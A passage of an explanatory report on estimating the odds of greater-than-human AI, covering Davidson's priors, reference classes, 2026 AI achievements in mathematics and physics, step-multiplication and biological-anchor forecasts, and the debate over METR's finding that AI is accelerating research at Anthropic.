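Davidson brings it in through the *first-trial probability*, which is the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. If this is 1/*N*, the chance for the next trial after *n* failures is

1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v* says how firmly the forecaster holds her starting opinion. Suppose she starts at 1/100 and sees 50 failures. If *v* is 0.1, her estimate collapses to 1/600. If *v* is 10, it barely moves, to 1/105. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and with *v* at 1 the chance of success within the next *k* trials has a simple form:

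*k* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice is 300. After 70 failures, that choice gives a probability of 10/379 (about 2.6%) for the next ten years and 74/443 (about 17%) by 2100.

He bases the 1/300 figure on reference classes. He finds one class most informative: ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that never reached their goal, so he discounts it and estimates a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300. A more optimistic reading, 50% within 50 years, gives 1/50.

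Two other classes set upper limits. By his count, perhaps two developments in history have transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a yearly chance below 1/130. He also argues that if he applied his method to every transformative technology that scientists were trying to build in 2020, a first-trial probability much above 1/100 would predict implausibly many breakthroughs per decade.

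Notable mathematical conjectures are the class with the best data, and about one in 170 is solved each year. Davidson considers this class the least informative because he doubts that settling a conjecture is much like building AGI. The table applies his formula to 70 years without success.

| Basis for the first-trial probability | First trial | Within ten years | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 12% | 51% |
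| Goals of scientific fields, optimistic | 1/50 | 8% | 38% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4% | 24% |
| Goals of scientific fields, conservative | 1/300 | 2.6% | 17% |
| Goals of scientific fields, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.3% | 2.4% |

Past failures lower the odds surprisingly little. Someone who started with a 1/300 chance of success per year would now put it at 1/370, because a person who expected a task to take centuries shouldn't be much discouraged when it isn't finished after 70 years.

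The long record of failure can't by itself justify very low odds. Suppose a sceptic gives 1% by 2060. With *v* at 1 and a count from 1956, the formula yields 1% only if *N* is about 3,300. That means that in 1956 he would have expected to wait about 3,300 years for an even chance of success. He may have good reasons for that expectation, but they can't include the 70 failures, which came later. The record doesn't support odds of 50% by 2060 either. Even Laplace's rule gives only 32%, and reaching 50% with it would require ignoring every failure before the 1990s.

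### When to start counting, and what to count

There is a case for ignoring some past failures, since a failure is informative only if the people involved had a real chance of succeeding. Davidson notes that computing power comparable with the brain's first became affordable in about 2000. Others might start counting earlier than 1956, because philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around 1650, and people have been trying to save themselves work since the first societies.

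| Counting starts in | Failed years | Ten-year chance, Laplace's rule | Ten-year chance, first trial 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 26 | 27% | 3.0% |
| 1956 | 70 | 12% | 2.6% |
| 1650 | 376 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 5000 BC | About 7,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The start date makes a large difference under Laplace's rule but much less under Davidson's, unless the count goes back thousands of years. Davidson thinks the last row is misleading anyway, because technology advanced far less in a Bronze Age year than it does in a year now. When he weights each year by its technical progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 140 to 220 modern years.

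A few dozen people worked on AI just after 1956 and many thousands do now, so perhaps each trial should be a unit of work rather than a year. Davidson counts one trial each time the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI grows by 1%. He assumes that the number of researchers has grown by about 11% a year in AI and by 4.3% a year across all American research, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

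More past trials lower the estimated chance that each future trial succeeds, but there are also more future trials. For someone who starts at 1/300, the second effect is larger. On the same assumptions, if AI research keeps growing at that pace, the ten-year chance from 2026 is about 5% instead of 2.6%, and the chance by 2100 is 28% instead of 17%.

He also tries counting 1% increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. This raises the odds further, because computing got about a hundred billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020 and companies were spending ever more on it. These were his estimates in 2021 for AGI by 2036:

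| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He combined these methods, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. He chose the weights by intuition, and other choices he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18% for 2036.

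An online commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method by the research group Epoch AI, called it "useless". The commenter couldn't see what a "first trial" for AGI would be, or why it should have a sensible probability. No literal yearly trial decides whether AGI arrives. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to describe an opinion about how much effort the task will need. With *v* at 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to "even odds within 299 years of effort", which a person can believe without believing in trials.

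His method has a more serious limitation, which he acknowledges. It considers only the size of the research effort each year since 1956 and the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet. It ignores what AI programs can do, so the odds are the same whether the year's best program plays draughts badly or proves a famous theorem. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term odds too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. The same omission could now make them too low.

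### Other classes, and how to choose between them

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects a wider range of reference classes, including the rise of more intelligent species, the power of governments and corporations, defects in consumer products, and earlier inventions. Most of them concern what would happen after superhuman AI arrives. The class of inventions comes closest to the question of whether it will arrive. Freitas-Groff estimates that between 1.25% and 17.8% of inventions that might have been expected to transform society did so, depending on what counts as a major invention and as a transformation. These figures are a reason to discount excited claims about any new technology, but they don't measure how often engineers fail to build something in the first place, because every invention in the class exists.

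The result from his collection also depends heavily on the type of average. His estimates of the share of species that die out when a much more intelligent one appears run from 0 to 67%. Their ordinary weighted average is 6.7%, but their weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the figures together and takes a root, is 0.5%. Someone who averages reference classes for the arrival of AI also has to choose between these methods.

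Critics of the approach call it "reference-class tennis". One person cites the industrial revolution, another cites perpetual motion, and neither changes their mind. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks comparing past cases is still worthwhile, because it shows which comparison each person's view depends on. For example, to get more than about 6% for the next ten years from Davidson's formula with a 1956 start and calendar years, a forecaster has to treat AI as more tractable than the most generous of Davidson's upper limits allows. The forecaster can then explain why, and an opponent can dispute that reason instead of the number.

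### Whether one field counts as an instance

There are now many past cases of machines surpassing the best people at an intellectual task, though each covers only a small part of what "greater-than-human AI" means. Before 1997, no machine had beaten a reigning world chess champion in a match, and a critic could have said that the odds of it were unknowable because it had never happened. The same could have been said before a machine first beat a top Go player.

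If only a program with greater-than-human intelligence counts as a relevant case, nobody can give odds for one until it has been built, and the same would be true of every first event. It is more useful to ask what programs that surpass people in only some abilities imply about the odds of building one that surpasses them overall.

Past cases bear on the odds in two directions. The forecaster described earlier gave machines a 95% chance of surpassing the best humans at each of 20 abilities by 2060, and so a 36% chance at all 20 if the abilities advance independently. If machines have now surpassed the best humans at 12 of them, only eight remain, and her chance for all 20 rises to 0.95⁸, or 66%.

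But engineers probably succeeded first with the abilities that were easiest for machines, so the eight that remain may be the hardest. If she now gives each of them only 80%, her chance for all eight is 17%, lower than when she started. She would have to give each about 88% to match her starting chance. Whether a run of successes should make her more confident therefore depends on how hard the remaining abilities are, which she can't learn by counting successes.

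The systems of 2026 also differ from a chess program, which can only play chess. The newest results come from general-purpose models, each of which can prove theorems, do physics and handle office work, so for the first time the cases in different fields partly involve the same machine.

### Where AI exceeded people in 2026

The clearest successes are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. He worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

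According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The best human mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years.

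However, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a case of a person and a machine together surpassing people. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an employee had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis three months earlier, and that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians knew that at least 41.6% of certain points, the zeros of Riemann's function, lie where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for the eventual proof himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

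Other results needed less help. *Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt (cited in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). In the same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In September, an internal OpenAI model had settled a question about the equations for flowing fluids that, like the Riemann hypothesis, carries a million-dollar prize. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls it only the second such prize problem to be solved.

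*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics, each with an answer that nobody could guess or look up. A world expert in the right specialty would need about a day or less for a typical one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right without hints, at an average cost of under $3. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but they consulted the experts and found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions.

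One problem is to work out how a known calculation about black holes changes when space-time has four dimensions instead of five. A physicist who helped write the original paper took about a day to adapt it. Two weaker models reused the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra got the right answer. No physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so Astra's range is already wider than any one person's.

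Other evidence suggests that tests of this kind underrated AI. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-grade the answers on leading physics tests. They found that many evaluations were broken and that the best models were close to the maximum score.

Chandra and colleagues think some models may now surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculation, but not at research as a whole. Their problems are what they call "turn-the-crank" exercises, in which a researcher applies known techniques to a slightly new case. Before that stage, a physicist has to decide which question is worth asking and, if it proves too hard, find an easier one that is just as interesting. In their experience, current models are poor at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems, they focus on details that people find dull. The models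 had also produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues admit that they haven't measured any of this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

### Where people were still ahead

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested invention, a part of research that its physics counterpart left out. AI models tried to come up with a better way of training AI. Their results were compared with those of a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models had never seen this method. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computer time, but the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

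This is a single method, and an unusually successful one. Many human researchers also spend months on ideas that don't work, and a typical one with the same budget might not have reached 15% either. But greater-than-human AI has to beat the best people, who did find the method. Newer models did better, though not as well as the human method. They already knew of that method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could invent one like it.

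People often explain such uneven results by saying that AI does well wherever a computer can check the answer. That fits the proofs and the physics but not this experiment, since a computer can measure exactly how much a training method helps. The speed of checking may matter more. A proof checker can reject a bad step almost at once, while a researcher testing a training method has to pay for each attempt and wait for the result.

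Ordinary paid work is another weak area. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that had solved nearly every physics problem. The best system therefore did worse than the professional on more than half of the projects, though the top score has risen quickly from 2.5% in October 2025.

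In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) also gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The best two models scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller trial by an Epoch researcher, AI had failed every task.

People also used to be clearly better at learning on the job, since a new employee improves with practice and most AI models didn't, but that gap is closing. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) reports that three of the newest models improved over ten plays of the same board game by nearly as much as people do. However, ten games are much less practice than a year in a job, and a board game has the same rules each time.

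### What would count as an instance

No system has yet outperformed the best people at virtually every intellectual task. In 2026, one system outperformed experts at physics calculations but did worse than ordinary professionals at most freelance projects, and no system has closed that gap.

Even a system with a perfect score on the present tests wouldn't meet the definition of greater-than-human intelligence. A system that scored 100% on the Remote Labor Index would only have matched a professional on every project, while the definition requires beating the best. A model that fully reinvented one training method would only have equalled one team of researchers once.

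Some results would come much closer. A model might repeatedly invent better training methods than human researchers found in the same period. It might also choose and solve a physics problem of its own, with a result that specialists judged more important than anything their colleagues had done that year. If one system did both, and clients also preferred its freelance work to that of the most sought-after people in each trade, critics would struggle to find an intellectual task that people still did better.

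A fair test of whether a program has greater-than-human intelligence would compare one system with the best person in each of many fields, on tasks its makers hadn't seen. Sceptics should choose many of the tasks, which would have to include work that takes months and work that is hard to grade. If the system won in nearly every field, it would be the first program shown to have greater-than-human intelligence.

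People might take some time to recognise a program with greater-than-human intelligence. A proof checker can confirm a theorem in a day, but physicists may need years to tell whether somebody chose the right problem to work on.

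## How current evidence is turned into a probability

Forecasters estimate the probability of greater-than-human AI from what they can measure now. Some multiply the chances of the steps that lead to it, some compare computers with brains, and some extend recent trends. All of these methods need inputs that nobody knows well.

### Multiplying the steps

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on the odds of AGI by 2043, meaning AI that people could train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the probability at 0.4%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both authors thought AGI would probably arrive eventually.

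They estimated ten chances, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| One person's work costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
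| Industry massively expands chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The 16% for cost lowers the overall probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and that the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most. That would leave a gap of 1,000, so AGI would have to need no more than about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They gave an 80% chance that its needs lie within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. Spreading that 80% evenly over the eight factors of ten in this range, and dividing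 the other 20% equally between the two ends, gives about a 20% chance that AGI needs so little computation, which is close to their 16%.

Raising the probability of a step that is already likely has little effect on the total. If pandemics were certain not to interfere, the total would rise only from 0.40% to 0.44%. But changes in the same direction compound across steps. Halving every step's chance of failure, so that a 60% chance of success becomes 80% and a 16% chance becomes 58%, raises the total to 12%, thirty times the original.

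The low figure is also due in large part to the contest's definition, which requires robots, mass production and a limit on price. This report's definition of greater-than-human AI requires none of these. Without those three steps, the same figures give about 9%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the main objection to their own method. They wrote that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and that the result is too low if the list ignores alternative routes or treats connected steps as independent. Nate Silver probably treated connected steps as independent when he estimated Trump's chances of winning the nomination.

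Treating the steps of a project as independent when they are not can produce a large error. Suppose a project has five steps and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the project has about a 3% chance. But her 50% may reflect doubt about whether the whole problem is easy, with a 90% chance at every step, or hard, with a 10% chance. If she thinks easy and hard are equally likely, the project's chance is about 30%. Success at the first step suggests that the problem is easy, so she should then raise her estimate for the second step from 50% to 82%.

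Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had described the steps generally enough to cover any route, and had allowed for connections between the steps. For example, they assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than the world of 2023, and would also run a higher risk of war. This is a reasonable defence of those steps, but their 16% is harder to defend this way because they doubted that AI would speed up hardware progress much.

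Part of this reasoning is now out of date. Each of the physics calculations described earlier would typically take a physicist up to a day, and an eight-hour day at $25 an hour costs $200. GPT-6 Astra did them for under $3 each on average. So for work that AI can already do, the price fell below the limit 17 years before the deadline. General-purpose models also have expert skill in more subjects than anyone could learn in a lifetime, which makes it less doubtful that AI can learn faster than people. Neither step is complete, since the best system still does worse than professionals on most freelance projects. If the chances of both steps rise to 90% and the others stay the same, the total rises from 0.4% to 5%.

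The robots are still missing, and Erdil's laundry-folding ones are only a prediction for the end of 2027.

### Comparing computers with the brain

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She reasoned roughly as follows:

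1. Estimate how much computation a brain does. Her central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations per second, with 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ both plausible.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a program of similar ability. One low figure is what a single brain does while growing up, which is 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years), or 10²⁴ operations. The highest is what all nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹. Between these, she extrapolated from the training of existing neural networks.
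3. Estimate how much computation the largest project could afford each year, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets.
4. Give each possible requirement a weight. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the total weight of the requirements that somebody could afford by then.

This gave about even odds by the early 2050s. Two years later she moved her own median to about 2040.

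The high requirement is 10^17 times the low one. If affordable computation grew tenfold every three years, a project would reach the high requirement 51 years after the low one. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgement. People also disagree on the first step, the figure for the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure is 100,000 to a million times Cotra's, a difference of 15 to 18 years at the same rate of growth.

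In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a language model, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. By Cotra's central estimate, that is more than a brain performs in 30 years, but PaLM didn't transform the world. This counts against the low requirement in the range but doesn't test the higher ones.

### Extending trends

Forecasters now have more direct evidence, because AI systems can do enough useful work for people to measure how quickly the systems improve. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. AI Engineer's account of a talk by METR's Joel Becker stresses that this is not how long the AI runs. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024.

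To extend the trend, a forecaster chooses a horizon that would amount to some milestone and calculates:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The table applies this to a hypothetical model with a horizon of one hour, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Target horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of work | 69 months | 50 months |
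| One year of work | 60 months | 44 months |

Daniel Kokotajlo changed both inputs in April 2026 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR's revised measurements showed a faster trend and new models had kept up with it. He also cut the horizon he thought necessary for the Automated Coder from three years to one (at an 80% success rate) because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The required horizon is closer to an opinion than the doubling time, which comes from measurement. In the table, the two changes together bring the date forward by 25 months.

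By August the AI Futures Project was less happy with this method. Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate or double faster and faster. Becker adds that testers may not have time to build and check very long tasks before they need the next set.

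The forecasters therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain above normal speed (the uplift minus 1) doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift is now 2, that the gain doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, though different estimates would change the date.

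| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 3.6 months, from Anthropic's surveys | November 2027 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months, Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

METR thought its study's figures were too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The staff survey's figures are probably too high, since people in METR's early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026).

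The full *AI Futures Model* puts these measures into a simulation of AI research. It tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As AI improves, it speeds up the research that makes software more efficient. Each forecaster gives a range for each uncertain input, and the simulation runs many times with values drawn from those ranges. If 40 runs in 100 reach a milestone before 2029, the model's probability is 40%. The forecaster then adjusts the result for anything the model leaves out.

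Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder both moved about two years earlier in 2026.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue |

The forecasters made these two revisions in the same direction shortly after moving the other way, so the revisions may not show that they react too slowly. When the AI Futures Project introduced the model in December 2025, its dates for full coding automation were three to five years later than those from the group's previous model, partly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

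### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

By far the largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the pace had doubled (range 1.3 to 3 times) compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

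The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. After October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that other assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. Brinsa adds that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could make the later speedup look larger than it is.

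The estimate also depends on which models are included. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But when models from every developer are included, the estimate falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

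A separate analysis by Epoch AI provides evidence that progress has sped up, but not a precise estimate of how much. On three of its four measures, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Several techniques changed at about the same time, so some of the faster progress may come from those changes rather than from AI doing research.

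METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

### From twice as fast to 35–65%

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get roughly this number is to treat speed-ups as multiplying, so that 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

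A speed-up of 1.7 or 2 sounds modest, but AI must be helping researchers far more than that if it is the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling:

1. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which haven't sped up, and partly from better software. To double the total, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (If software normally supplies two-thirds of progress, for example, ⅓ + ⅔ × 2.5 = 2.)
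2. Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for their experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its old trend, researchers' speed has to rise by the *square* of the improvement. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 here, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes more help than starting it did. That raises her estimate to about 10.

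An uplift of 10 means each researcher does ten days' work in a day. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods to estimate when AI could take over the research entirely. Their milestone is the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI.

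| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
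| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods give similar dates, but they aren't independent. They rely on overlapping data from one company, and an error in METR's estimate or in the staff's reports would affect more than one of them.

Keeping only the matching runs applies Bayes' theorem, because it discards every simulated future that the evidence contradicts. But in August the model's estimated chance of that speed-up was below 4%, so the February date comes from a small and unusual group of runs. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

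Such a surprising result is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose someone had given a 4% chance to a speed-up this large. She thinks METR would be 80% likely to report one if it were real, and 10% likely to report one by mistake if it weren't. After the report, she should give it (0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1), or 25%. Someone who started at 30% and assumed the same error rates should now give it 77%. Mowshowitz was roughly in this second position. He had expected something like METR's result, and was surprised that so many others hadn't.

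The last step is from the Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI, which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A person might reach a figure in that range by estimating an 80% chance that AI takes over research early enough and a 60% chance that it then produces TED-AI in the time left. Multiplying the two gives 48%.

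All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. If the same person thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay TED-AI beyond 2027, her overall probability falls to about 34%.

### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings when he wrote an explainer on them, but he grew less comfortable with that position as he thought about it. His first objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), is to the step from automated research to TED-AI. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, and its report contains no evidence against a view often held by people who expect superintelligence to take much longer. They accept that AI companies will automate their research, but think progress elsewhere will then have to wait for other things, such as data from fields where little has been collected.

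Suppose METR's report leads two people to raise the probability they give to research being automated in time from 40% to 80%. One thinks there is a 60% chance that TED-AI would then follow before 2028, so her overall probability rises from 24% to 48%. The other puts that chance at 10%, so his rises from 4% to 8%. Both have responded correctly to the report, and most of their remaining disagreement is about whether automated research would lead to TED-AI by then, which METR didn't measure.

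His other main argument is about the cause of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for *training*, but it didn't rule out faster growth in computing power for *experiments*. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more of it, because otherwise their ideas would wait in a queue. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

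(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

The table shows how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double, calculated with this formula and again assuming that software normally supplies two-thirds of progress. Every figure would be higher if the calculation included the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Research computing power, compared with its old trend | Speed-up researchers need |
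|---|---|
| On trend | 5.3 times |
| Double | 3.0 times |
| Four times | 1.7 times |

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for growth in R&D compute. If this is right, the trend is less likely to accelerate by itself. Better AI can keep making researchers faster, but extra computing power costs money, and a company can't keep increasing it much faster than before.

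Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped researchers up as much as they report. By Greenblatt's formula, if researchers work seven times as fast with AI, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments to losing its AI. Under a further assumption about how well researchers work in parallel, it should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's staff would reject both trades.

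OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar choice. The median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

The comparison favours his case somewhat, because GPT-5.2 was already helping researchers and the survey measured only the extra benefit of newer models. The full effect of AI at OpenAI must be larger than 1.3, and Anthropic's might be larger still. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too wide for this to explain fully. People may answer such polls by recalling the times AI helped them most. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a week, but he doesn't think AI makes all of his work five times as fast.

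He also cites Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence. Many people, Tadepalli included, had thought it was falling behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had better AI to help with their research. Its latest models then did very well in public tests, which is hard to explain if this help now decides who leads. He concedes that its unreleased models may still be behind.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

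Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Full publication might not settle the question, since METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

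The most useful figures would be Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing power for experiments. If spending stayed on its old trend while progress doubled, Tadepalli's explanation would fail, and AI would be the far more likely cause. If spending grew to four times the trend, researchers would need to be only about 1.7 times as fast to explain the doubling, which is closer to what OpenAI's survey implies than to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported.

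A trial would measure researchers' speed better than any poll. A company could assign similar projects at random to teams with its newest model and teams with one from 2025, give both the same computing power, and compare what they achieve. This would slow the company's research, because half the teams would work with worse tools for months.

Neither kind of data would show whether automated research leads quickly to TED-AI. The best evidence on that would come from work with no quick, clear test of success, such as freelance projects. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If scores on work without clear answers also begin to rise twice as fast, the bottleneck Tadepalli describes will look less likely. Outsiders can check this without Anthropic's permission by testing its released models, though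 those lag behind the ones its own researchers use.

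## How forecasts of AI have turned out

Computer scientists have been predicting since the 1950s that machines would become as able as humans. Their record is one way to judge whether the odds people give about AI are informative.

Some early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The same year, Good called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Elon Musk later predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, lists this as a miss.

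Some of these failures are worse than others. Simon expressed no doubt, so his forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. If Good's phrase meant 60%, his forecast scores 0.36. Someone who gives many events a 60% chance should expect about four in ten of them not to happen.

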